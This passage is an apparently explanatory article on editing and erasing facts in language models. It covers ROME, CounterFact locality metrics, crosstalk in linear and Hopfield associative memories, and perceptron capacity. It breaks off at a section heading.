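# Memory capacity and the side effects of editing or erasing facts in language models

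## What it means to edit or erase a fact in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the predictions are good. In the process, the model learns many facts, such as that Paris is in France or that Leonardo DiCaprio is American. Knowledge editing changes one of these facts by changing some of the weights, without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning removes knowledge. Both tend to have side effects on other knowledge, perhaps because the same weights serve many facts.

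Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, discuss an edit that makes DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. A few other answers should change with it. The currency of his country should become the Syrian pound, and his main language is supposed to become Arabic. An American who took Syrian citizenship would presumably go on speaking English, though, so the list of what should change is open to argument. Nearly everything else should stay the same, including the citizenship of every other actor.

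After the edit, however, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 were prone to answer "Syria" when asked about DiCaprio's language. They also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Qin and colleagues note that models edited with recent methods get the edited fact right more than 90% of the time, but struggle to reach 50% on the facts that should follow from it.

An edit can also damage facts it should have left unchanged. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) gives the example of a deliberately false edit that names Amsterdam as Oman's head of government. After this edit, a model gave Amsterdam as Oman's capital and placed the country in western Europe, on the North Sea.

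### Inside a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers added. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

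A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on one token's vector at a time. Writing h for the residual stream, a for what attention adds and m for what the MLP adds, one layer does this:

h(new) = h(old) + a + m

After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities for the next token.

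*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which a model must complete a sentence about Michael Jordan with "basketball". Attention first copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP there combines the two names and adds what it has stored about that person, including basketball. Attention then carries this information to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

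### Vectors, overlap and right angles

The rest depends on the inner product of two arrows, which we compute by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. Imagine three arrows of length one that start at the same point, with one pointing east, (1, 0), one pointing north, (0, 1), and one in between, (0.8, 0.6). The inner product of east and north is 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, and these arrows are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. The slanted arrow's inner product is 0.8 with east and 0.6 with north. For arrows of length one, the inner product is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are orthogonal.

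Only two directions on a sheet of paper can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. Similarly, a vector in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can be mutually orthogonal. Many more directions fit if they can overlap slightly, and a model that represents more items than it has dimensions has to use such overlapping directions.

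### Keys and values

An MLP block consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear step in between. The first matrix holds one vector for each neuron. The block takes the inner product of each neuron's vector with the residual stream, and the nonlinear step turns the result into the neuron's activation (in the simplest version, by setting negative numbers to zero). The second matrix holds an output vector for each neuron. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the block's output as the sum of all the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

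That looks much like a lookup table, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested whether it behaves like one in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text openings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In the upper layers, the neurons' output vectors also partly predicted the next word. The word a vector favoured matched the one that actually followed the neuron's top example in up to 3.5% of cases, against 0.0004% by chance.

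In the same experiments, a typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in roughly 68% of cases or more, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its neurons. So although the experiments support the view of a layer as a lookup table, they also suggest that each entry is spread over many neurons.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) provided a second line of evidence. Its method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". The second adds noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the prediction mostly fails. The third keeps the noise but restores a single internal vector to its value from the normal run, and the experimenter measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

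Across more than 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, restoring just the MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring just attention's recovered only 1.6.

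Meng and colleagues also changed the meaning of "key" and "value", and work on editing has largely followed them. Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as having its own key and value. In the newer usage, a key is the whole pattern of neuron activations that a layer uses to look up a fact, such as the pattern at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". The value is the vector that the second matrix returns for that key, and it pushes the model towards an answer, here "Paris". A matrix that returns the right value for each of many keys is called a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s.

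These models read from left to right, so the key at "DiCaprio" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is a citizen of" or "speaks". A new value that pushes the output strongly towards "Syria" is therefore present for both questions, which may partly explain why the model answered "Syria" to both.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. A change in one layer can override information in another, so a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still considers the evidence that MLPs store facts strong, but part of that evidence comes from editing experiments, which are open to the same objection. It is safer to say that MLPs hold much of what a model recalls about a subject than that a given fact is stored in a given layer.

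### What an edit should do, and how to measure it

Papers on editing usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Leonardo DiCaprio, citizen of, United States). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. This format is convenient but somewhat crude. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, although a person would consider them the same fact.

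Researchers usually measure an edit in three ways. *Success* (also "efficacy" or "reliability") is whether the model now gives the new object. *Generalisation* is whether it still does so when the wording changes. *Locality* (also "specificity") is whether facts unrelated to the edit have stayed the same. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) reproduces a typical record from CounterFact, the collection of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built for this purpose. The edit moves Leonardo Balada's employment from Pittsburgh to Paris. The generalisation test rewords the prompt to "Leonardo Balada worked in" and puts an irrelevant sentence about an army training camp before it. The locality test checks where the model says Carlo Rovelli was employed, which should still be Pittsburgh.

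For success and generalisation, CounterFact counts how often the new object is more probable than the old one. For locality it counts how often a neighbour such as Rovelli keeps the old object ahead of the new. On 7,500 records, GPT-2 XL scored as follows, in percent:

| Editing method | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
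| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the weight changes) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME (one calculated change to one MLP matrix) | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

All four methods succeed in making the edit, so success alone barely distinguishes them. Plain fine-tuning damages nearly half of the neighbouring facts. Limiting the weight changes preserves most of those facts, but the edit then often fails when the question is reworded. ROME did well on both measures with one edit at a time. Long runs of edits are harder. In *ALOE* (2026), when ROME answered reworded questions on the newer Qwen3-8B, its locality was at most 0.20 on a scale to 1. The new method in that paper kept locality at 0.98 or higher in every test, so long runs of edits don't have to cause such heavy damage.

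Locality is also the hardest of the three to measure well. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, gave an unedited Llama-3 model 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a common benchmark. Its answers matched the benchmark's in only about a third of cases. On the other questions, a wrong answer after an edit doesn't show that the model lost knowledge, because it never had that knowledge. CounterFact's test, by contrast, is too lenient. It only compares Pittsburgh with Paris as Rovelli's workplace, so it can miss an edit that changes the model's answer from Pittsburgh to Chicago. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's output before and after the edit, without a reference answer.

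The reference used to measure locality can change how a result is interpreted. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines locality as agreement with the unedited model, so an unedited model would score 100. But the paper reports a score of 15.5 for an unedited model, so the scoring must have used some other reference. An edited model that scores 13.5 in the same column has therefore lost little, even though 13.5 looks very low on its own.

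### What erasing a fact should do

Unlearning removes information without installing a new object in its place. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which a developer divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, so most methods adjust the existing weights to make the model perform worse on the forget set while maintaining its performance on the retain set.

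Requests to erase facts or skills don't fit this scheme well. Nobody has a complete list of the documents from which a model learned that DiCaprio is American, and a forget set chosen for convenience will leave some out. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore states the aim more loosely, as removing the influence of unwanted data and the abilities that come with it, without affecting "causally unrelated information".

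A model can also stop giving an answer while still storing the knowledge behind it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, therefore sort methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it, and add that many of the removal methods may only suppress it in practice. The difference shows up only when someone tries to recover the knowledge rather than just asking the question again, so tests on dangerous knowledge include recovery attempts.

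### Two meanings of "ripple effects"

Researchers use the phrase "ripple effects" for two nearly opposite things. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the further changes that an edit logically requires. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. An edit that places Rome in France would require many such changes, from the location of the Colosseum to the language of the city. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for unintended changes, including changes to facts unrelated in meaning to the edited one.

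*Propagation* means that facts that follow from the edited one change with it, as they should. *Spillover* means that facts that should stay the same also change, as Oman's capital did. DiCaprio's language is an odd failure of propagation, because the answer did change, but to "Syria" instead of "Arabic". Propagation also differs from generalisation in the narrow sense, which means that an edit still holds when the question is paraphrased. Some papers, including *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), use "generalization" more broadly to cover new and more complex tasks as well.

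Solving one problem makes the other harder to solve. A memory that stored every fact separately would have no spillover, but it would also have no propagation, because nothing would connect DiCaprio's citizenship to his language.

Shared storage is a natural explanation for spillover, because if two keys overlap, changing the value for one also affects the other. It explains the missing Arabic less well. A store of separate key-value pairs has no step that derives one fact from another, so that failure could occur even in a nearly empty memory. Suppressed knowledge may return because the method never changed the stored fact. It is still unclear which of these failures result from packing many items into the same weights, and so should grow as the memory fills, and which would occur even in a model with spare capacity.

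## How memories stored in the same weights disturb each other

When one matrix holds many key-value pairs, looking up one also brings back a little of the others. The simplest example is the linear associative memory, which two 1972 papers describe with nearly the same mathematics. Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* presents it as a device for storing and searching data, and Anderson's *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* presents it as a model of one group of brain cells connecting to another.

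### Adding pairs to one matrix

To store a key k with a value v, multiply every number in v by every number in k and write the products in a table. This table is the outer product of v and k, or v kᵀ in symbols. To store n pairs, add up their tables:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Each pair changes nearly every weight in the matrix, so each weight contains contributions from nearly every pair. Anderson chose the name "interactive memory" because the items interact in storage. Subtracting a pair's table from the matrix removes that pair.

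Recall means multiplying M by a key. When an outer product v kᵀ multiplies some vector q, the result is v scaled by the inner product of k and q. So if all keys have length one, looking up the first key gives

M k₁ = v₁ + (k₂·k₁) v₂ + … + (kₙ·k₁) vₙ

The first term is the right value. The remaining terms are what Kohonen also called crosstalk. They add every other stored value to the result, in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the key in use. If the keys are all orthogonal, the overlaps are zero and recall is perfect, but keys with d dimensions allow at most d such key-value pairs.

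Suppose the matrix stores "Paris" under the key (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" under the key (0.8, 0.6) for the Colosseum. The keys overlap by 0.8, so the Eiffel Tower's key returns 1 × Paris + 0.8 × Rome. That is a poor copy of "Paris", but Paris is still the strongest answer. If the matrix also stores "Paris" under the key (0, 1) for the Louvre, the Colosseum's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's by 0.8 and with the Louvre's by 0.6. Either overlap alone would leave Rome as the strongest answer, but together they make the Colosseum's key return 1 × Rome + 1.4 × Paris, so the strongest answer is wrong.

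The same formula describes an edit. To replace the Eiffel Tower's value with a new one, we add to the matrix the difference between the new and old values times the Eiffel Tower's key. The Colosseum's result then shifts by 0.8 of that difference, and this shift is the spillover.

With many dimensions and random keys, the overlaps are much smaller. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1,024. If the values are unrelated too, their contributions point in different directions and partly cancel, so their squared lengths add up, not their lengths. Each of the other n − 1 pairs adds about 1/d to the squared length of the crosstalk, for a total of about (n − 1)/d, which is almost exactly the load, n/d. At a load of 1, the crosstalk is about as long as the right value. The crosstalk grows steadily as the memory fills, so this kind of memory doesn't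 suddenly break at a particular load.

Because each pair is spread over the whole matrix, the memory can still work with many connections missing. Kohonen simulated a memory for patterns on a grid of 140 points, with only 4,000 randomly placed connections instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix. Given part of a stored pattern, it still recalled most of that pattern. For the same reason, deleting a few weights can't remove a pair from such a memory.

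Some matrices store the facts better than a sum of outer products does. If no key is a linear combination of the others, some matrix returns every value exactly, even when the keys overlap. For the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum alone, that matrix uses a negative weight to cancel the overlap of 0.8. Choosing it requires considering all the keys together, whereas each outer product depends on a single pair. Gradient descent can find such cancellations, so the simple formula probably overstates crosstalk between facts that a model learned together. The formula is more informative about a change that someone adds later without such corrections.

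### Hopfield's network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used the same kind of matrix but read it differently. Each of his network's N neurons is either on (1) or off (0), and a memory is a pattern of these states across all the neurons. Any large enough part of a pattern can bring back the whole, so there is no separate key.

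The weight between each pair of neurons starts at zero. Storing a memory adds 1 to the weight if the two neurons are in the same state in that memory, and subtracts 1 if their states differ. This is the outer-product rule again, with each memory serving as both key and value.

Recall starts from a partial or damaged pattern. The neurons update one at a time, in random order. Each one adds up its weights to the neurons that are on, then switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. The weight between two neurons is the same in both directions, and Hopfield showed that this symmetry prevents any switch from raising the pattern's energy. The network therefore settles into a stable pattern, like a ball coming to rest in a valley.

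If the input to a linear memory is 60% one key and 40% another, the output is the same mixture of the two values. Given a similar mixture, Hopfield's network will most likely settle on the first memory alone, because its units switch all-or-nothing.

Whether a memory is stable depends on how the signal compares with the noise. Suppose the network is exactly in one of its n memories, and consider a single neuron. About N/2 neurons are on. The current memory contributed 1 or −1 to each of the weights connecting them to this neuron, always in the direction that keeps this neuron as it is, so the signal is about N/2. Each of the other n − 1 memories also contributed 1 or −1 to each weight, but with random signs. A sum of (n − 1)N/2 random signs has a typical size of √((n − 1)N/2). The neuron makes a mistake if this noise is larger than the signal and opposes it.

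Hopfield calculated the error rate for 10 memories stored in 100 neurons. The signal is 50 and the noise is typically √450, or about 21, so a neuron makes an error only when the noise opposes the signal and is at least 2.36 times its typical size. The probability of this is 0.0091 for each neuron, so the chance that none of the 100 makes an error should be about e^(−0.91), or 0.40. In his simulation, the share of memories recalled perfectly was 0.6.

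The same formula gives predictions for the other two loads that he simulated:

| Memories in 100 neurons | Typical noise (signal: 50) | Error per neuron | Predicted share perfect | Result of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 0.0002 | 0.98 | Almost always perfect |
| 10 | 21 | 0.0091 | 0.40 | 0.6 perfect |
| 15 | 26 | 0.029 | 0.05 | About half had fewer than 5 errors; the rest ended up far from the memory |

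The prediction for 10 memories may be too low because it treats the neurons as independent. If two memories happen to resemble each other, many neurons receive strong noise at once. Errors then concentrate in a few memories, so more of the others have none.

The signal-to-noise ratio for n memories stored in N neurons is √(N/(2(n − 1))). It depends only on the number of memories per neuron, so a network twice as large can hold about twice as many. Hopfield estimated that a network can store about 0.15N memories "before error in recall is severe".

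Hopfield also tested memories that resembled each other. Two random patterns over 100 neurons differ in about 50 places. He stored seven random patterns and an eighth that differed from one of them in only 30, 20 or 10 places. With 30 differences, both similar memories were usually stable. With 20, they usually remained separate but shifted away from the patterns he had stored, and with 10, they often merged into one. Eight memories are well below the limit for a network of 100 neurons, so similar memories can damage each other even when the network has room for more.

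Another of Hopfield's simulations is relevant to erasing knowledge. He stored 500 memories in a network of 100 neurons, and none was stable. But he could still usually distinguish stored patterns from new ones by how quickly the neurons began to switch, which was faster for new patterns. The weights still held traces of memories that the network could not recall.

### Why recall collapses beyond a certain load

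Hopfield's estimate seemed to conflict with a proof that stored patterns are exactly stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them. For 10,000 neurons, this limit is 543 memories, while Hopfield's estimate is 1,500. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, resolved the conflict by calculating what happens in very large networks at a fixed load α = n/N. They used the replica method, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets and is not mathematically rigorous.

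They found that both limits are right, for different standards of recall. At a low load, the expected number of wrong neurons is about

N √(α/2π) e^(−1/(2α))

This drops below one roughly when α is less than 1/(2 ln N), which is the stricter limit. If a few errors are acceptable, the memories remain usable up to a load of about 0.138. Just below that load, only around 1.5% of the neurons are wrong. Above it, the network has no stable state that resembles a memory, so all the memories, including the newest, become irretrievable together. Sompolinsky (1988), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, plots the share of wrong neurons, which jumps at this load to 0.5, no better than chance.

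The figure of 0.138 is close to Hopfield's 0.15, but the two are only loosely comparable. Amit and colleagues gave their neurons the values 1 and −1, which Hopfield had calculated would double the number of memories at a given accuracy compared with the 1 and 0 he used. Hopfield's networks were also small, which makes a sharp threshold look more gradual. Both figures are for Hopfield's storage rule, and networks with better-chosen weights can store more memories.

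The noise in Hopfield's argument increases gradually with load, but the collapse is sudden because errors cause more errors. At a load of 0.138, when a network starts exactly in a stored memory, about 0.4% of its neurons initially receive input that switches them to the wrong state. These neurons then send wrong input to all the others, which weakens the signal and adds noise, so more neurons switch. Just below this threshold, the process stops with about 1.5% of neurons wrong. Just above it, each round of errors causes enough new ones to keep the process going until the memory is lost.

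The equations of Amit and colleagues express this as a condition that the final state has to satisfy. Let m be the agreement between that state and the memory, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If nothing else makes neurons switch at random, then

m = erf( m / √(2αr) )

The function erf rises from 0 to 1 as the signal outgrows the noise. The agreement m on the right produces the signal, and the neurons' response to that signal gives the m on the left. The number r, which is at least 1, measures how much feedback amplifies the noise. At the threshold, m is 0.967 and r is about 1.5. Beyond the threshold, the only solution is m = 0.

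Fixing r at 1 would stop the network from amplifying its own crosstalk. The equation would then have a solution with m above zero up to a load of 2/π (about 0.64), and m would decline smoothly to zero instead of dropping from 0.967. So the amplification causes both the low threshold and the sudden drop. Sompolinsky likewise attributes the collapse to strong nonlinearity and abundant feedback.

This makes it risky to apply the figure of 0.138 to a language model. An MLP block passes a vector through its matrices once, and the output doesn't return to the same block until the model processes the next token. This calculation doesn't imply a sharp threshold for a matrix that works this way. A model could still break down abruptly for other reasons, for example because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones.

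### A memory that forgets

A Hopfield network that keeps learning eventually exceeds its capacity and loses all its memories. Parisi (1986), in *A memory which forgets*, avoided this by limiting the strength of the weights. A new memory can still decrease a weight that has reached its maximum, but cannot increase it. Hopfield had already noticed the effect of such a limit in 1982, using weights restricted to whole numbers from −3 to 3.

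When weights have upper and lower limits, new memories gradually erase old ones. Each new pattern moves a weight one small step up or down. Until the weight reaches a limit, its value is the sum of all the steps so far. At a limit, a step that would push the weight further has no effect, and the weight's value then depends a little less on earlier patterns. After enough new patterns, its value is practically unrelated to the oldest ones.

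With the best choice of limit, the network can retrieve the most recent 0.04N patterns, however many came before them. For 10,000 neurons, that means the last 400. A network without the limit can hold up to about 1,380 patterns but loses them all if it stores more. Avoiding the collapse therefore reduces peak capacity by around 70%.

Lepre (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*, calculated how this forgetting works. The crosstalk is the same for patterns of any age, but a pattern's signal fades as newer patterns push it out of the weights. A tight limit on the weights makes the signal fade quickly, so the memory is short, while a loose limit preserves traces of so many old patterns that their combined noise drowns out the recent ones. In Lepre's units, the best limit is about 0.35, and above about 0.755 the network can't retrieve even the newest pattern. Simulations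 with up to 6,400 neurons broadly agreed with the calculations but could not determine exactly where retrieval ends.

Older patterns also become harder to retrieve before they disappear. Marinari (2019), in *Forgetting memories and their attractiveness*, found that the range of starting points that lead back to a pattern shrinks exponentially with the pattern's age. An old memory may therefore still be stable but retrievable only from a nearly complete cue.

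So a memory can lose an item in at least two ways. Crosstalk can mask an item that is still at full strength in the weights, or the item's own signal can fade. Testing only whether recall works doesn't show which of these happened.

### Keys that resemble each other

Most of the results so far assume random patterns or random keys. But a language model has to give similar texts similar keys, or it could hardly answer a reworded question. In *TANSAR*, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) worked out how overlapping keys affect a memory made of outer products. They designed this memory as an editable store to attach to a language model whose own weights stay fixed.

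Their measure is the mean squared crosstalk, ε², which is the squared length of the crosstalk averaged over all stored keys. If the right value has length one, then ε² = 0.25 means that the crosstalk is typically half as long as the right value. They proved that n pairs with keys of d dimensions can't achieve this standard unless

n ≤ d(1 + ε²)

The proof starts from a table of the overlaps between all n keys. Every key has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal contains n ones. Because the keys have only d dimensions, the squares of all the entries must add up to at least n²/d. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least n²/d − n for the overlaps between different keys, an average of at least n/d − 1 per key. If the values are orthogonal and of length one, and all pairs are stored in the matrix at equal strength, the squared crosstalk for a key equals the sum of its squared overlaps with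 the other keys. For random values, the same lower bound holds on average.

We can check this minimum with three arrows on a sheet of paper, where n = 3, d = 2 and n/d − 1 = 0.5. If the arrows point 120 degrees apart, each has an overlap of −0.5 with each of the other two, and the squared overlaps add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the minimum. Any less even arrangement gives a higher sum, averaged over the three arrows.

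The limit applies however cleverly someone chooses the keys, but it says nothing about how close realistic keys come to it. Abdulla and colleagues tested this with artificial keys. To imitate facts about related subjects, they built each key from a direction common to all keys, one of 64 topic directions, and a random remainder. Two keys on the same topic then overlapped by about 0.34, and two on different topics by about 0.04. A third set of keys had the average key subtracted from each one, a step known as centring. For d = 1,024, the mean squared crosstalk was:

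| Keys | 256 pairs | 1,024 pairs | 4,096 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Random | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| With topics | 1.13 | 4.20 | 17.30 |
| With topics, centred | 0.63 | 2.57 | 10.17 |

The random keys followed the load almost exactly. Topics multiplied the squared crosstalk by 4.2 to 4.5, and centring removed about 40% of it. For recall at ε² = 0.25, the arrangement of the keys matters far more than the theoretical maximum. The theorem allows up to 1,280 pairs, but the overlaps that Abdulla and colleagues measured imply 257 for random keys, 101 for centred topic keys and 58 for topic keys without centring.

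Yet Abdulla and colleagues found that the stored value most similar to the output was nearly always the right one. In their tests with random values, this was true in at least 98% of cases up to n = 4d. With 4,096 topic keys at d = 1,024, it was true in 99.5% of cases, although the crosstalk was about four times as long as the right value.

This is possible because the crosstalk is a mixture of thousands of values and doesn't point strongly towards any one of them. If the values also have 1,024 dimensions, crosstalk of length 4.2 adds only about 4.2/√1,024, or 0.13, to the score of a typical wrong answer, while the right answer scores about 1. A language model also has to pick an answer from a list of candidates, so it could probably tolerate a lot of this kind of crosstalk. The Louvre example went wrong because two overlapping keys had the same value. Related facts in a real model often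 share values, so random values are a favourable case.

The 98% figure is also for lookups that use exactly the stored key. In another experiment, Abdulla and colleagues stored about 3,450 pairs in a memory of the same width, asked questions that needed two to four lookups in a row, and added noise to each query to imitate rewording. Reading the whole matrix gave the right answer less than 2% of the time, although the load was lower than in the test with 4,096 pairs. The number of lookups can't be the main reason, since four lookups that each succeed 98% of the time would all succeed in 92% of cases. The noise and the more strongly overlapping keys presumably caused most of the errors, but the experiment doesn't measure their effects separately. A reworded question gives a language model a slightly different key, so this test may be closer to ordinary use, although it too used artificial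 keys and no language model.

### Sharper retrieval

Another way to reduce crosstalk is to change how the memory combines its contents. In 2016, Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield introduced a family of networks now usually called modern Hopfield networks, or dense associative memories. In the version closest to today's language models, the network compares a query with each stored key separately and turns the overlaps into weights with an exponential function. It then returns the weighted average of the values.

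If a query has an overlap of 1 with the right key and 0.8 with a wrong one, a linear memory returns their values in a ratio of 1 to 0.8. Applying an exponential function with a sharpness of 32 to the overlaps changes the ratio to e^(32 × 0.2), or about 600 to 1, so the wrong value practically disappears. Small overlaps with thousands of other keys also no longer add up to much. For random patterns, the capacity of networks that use such a function can grow exponentially with the number of neurons rather than proportionally.

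Abdulla and colleagues ran this method on the same multi-step questions, with the same keys and values. At a sharpness of 8 or more, the method answered every question correctly if they had first deleted the old version of each edited fact. At a sharpness of 1, the weights were nearly equal for all pairs and almost every answer was wrong.

Leaving the old facts in the memory reduced accuracy to between 76% and 78%, even at the highest sharpness. Nearly all the wrong answers followed an outdated fact. The old and new versions of a fact have almost identical keys, so no amount of sharpening separates them. The same memory, with the same number of dimensions, made no mistakes once the outdated facts were gone, so limited capacity did not cause the failure.

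A fixed weight matrix can't gain capacity in this way. The exponential function has to act on each overlap before the values are added, and a matrix of outer products has already added them. Multiplying the matrix by a key gives only the total. A later step can pick the strongest answer in that total, but if crosstalk has made "Paris" stronger than the correct answer, "Rome", sharpening makes "Paris" even more probable.

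Sharper retrieval also needs more storage, because the network has to keep every key and value separately. With 1,024 dimensions for both keys and values, a matrix has about a million numbers however many pairs it holds, while a separate list of 3,450 pairs has about seven million. The capacities of modern Hopfield networks are huge when measured per neuron of the pattern, but much less so per stored number.

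Transformers contain both kinds of memory. Attention compares the current token with each earlier one and weights the results exponentially, so it works like a modern Hopfield network that stores the text so far. An MLP block is a mixed case because the nonlinear step between its two matrices can make the keys for different facts overlap less than the vectors that entered the block, but the second matrix is linear. An edit to that matrix therefore spreads to overlapping keys, as it did from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum.

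## The most a single layer of weights can store

A Hopfield network fails beyond about 0.14 memories per neuron partly because its storage rule doesn't correct for overlaps between memories. Better weights can store more, up to a limit that no choice of weights can exceed. The simplest case is a single neuron.

### Counting what one neuron can learn

A perceptron is an artificial neuron that multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight and adds the results. It outputs +1 (yes) if the total is positive and −1 (no) if it is negative. Storing n patterns means finding weights that give the required output for each of n sets of inputs.

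A Hopfield network is a group of perceptrons, since each neuron has to take the right state given the states of the others. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (Mézard, 1989) points out that we can treat these neurons separately, as long as the weight from one neuron to another can differ from the weight back. The capacity of one perceptron is then also the capacity of the best possible network of this kind.

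In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), a forerunner of his better-known 1965 paper, Cover found the capacity of a perceptron by counting. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign yes or no to n patterns, and C(n, N) is the number of these assignments that a perceptron with N weights can reproduce.

Now add one more pattern. Every assignment that was possible before can continue with at least one answer for the new pattern, namely whatever the current weights happen to give. Both answers are possible only if some suitable weights give the new pattern a total of exactly zero, because a tiny change then tips it either way. Requiring that total to be zero removes one dimension of freedom, so this is true of C(n, N−1) assignments. Therefore

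C(n+1, N) = C(n, N) + C(n, N−1)

The argument requires every set of N patterns to be linearly independent, which is practically certain for random patterns with continuous values. For N = 2, a perceptron can reproduce all 4 assignments for two patterns, 6 of the 8 for three, and 8 of the 16 for four.

The share of assignments that a perceptron with N weights can reproduce for n patterns equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than N heads. If n is at most N, this probability is 1, so the perceptron can store any set of answers. At n = 2N, it is exactly one half. The share drops steeply around that point. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron can reproduce about 99% of the assignments for 1,900 patterns, but only 1.5% for 2,100. Cover therefore defined the capacity as two random patterns per weight.

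### Gardner's shrinking volume

Cover's count includes patterns that are barely on the right side of zero, so a tiny change in the input could flip them. In the late 1980s, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner found a method that can also require every pattern to be on the right side by a set margin. She measured how many weight settings store all the patterns, rather than counting assignments as Cover did.

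Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answers, so we can fix the length of the weight vector w at √N. The possible settings then form a sphere in N dimensions. Each stored pattern rules out part of the sphere, and the share that remains is

V = ∫ dμ(w) ∏ᵢ Θ( yᵢ (w·xᵢ)/√N − κ )

Here xᵢ is the i-th pattern, yᵢ is its required answer (+1 or −1), and κ is the margin. The function Θ is 1 if the pattern meets the margin and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only for weights that meet the margin on every pattern. The integral averages the product over the sphere.

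With no margin, one random pattern rules out half of the sphere. Further patterns remove more, and the question is when nothing remains. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity*, explain how the calculation identifies this point. It follows the typical overlap q between two weight settings chosen at random from those that still work. As the load increases, the remaining settings become more alike and q rises. At the limit q reaches 1, which means that the region has shrunk to a point. For random patterns, this happens at a load of

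α_c(κ) = 1 / ∫ from −κ to ∞ of (t + κ)² e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) dt

Before the weights are fitted to a pattern, its signal y(w·x)/√N is a random number with a typical size of 1. Some patterns already meet the margin by chance and have a shortfall of zero. The others fall short, and the integral in the formula is the average squared shortfall over all patterns. The perceptron is full when the squared shortfalls add up to N.

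Without a margin, half of the patterns have no shortfall and the average squared shortfall is 1/2, so the capacity is 2N, as Cover found. With a margin of κ = 1, the average squared shortfall is 1.92 and the capacity falls to 0.52N. With κ = 2, the capacity is only 0.20N. Mézard notes that larger margins allow recovery of a pattern from a more damaged version. The closest equivalent in a language model is probably an edit that still works when rewording the question changes the key slightly.

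### Three limits and three standards

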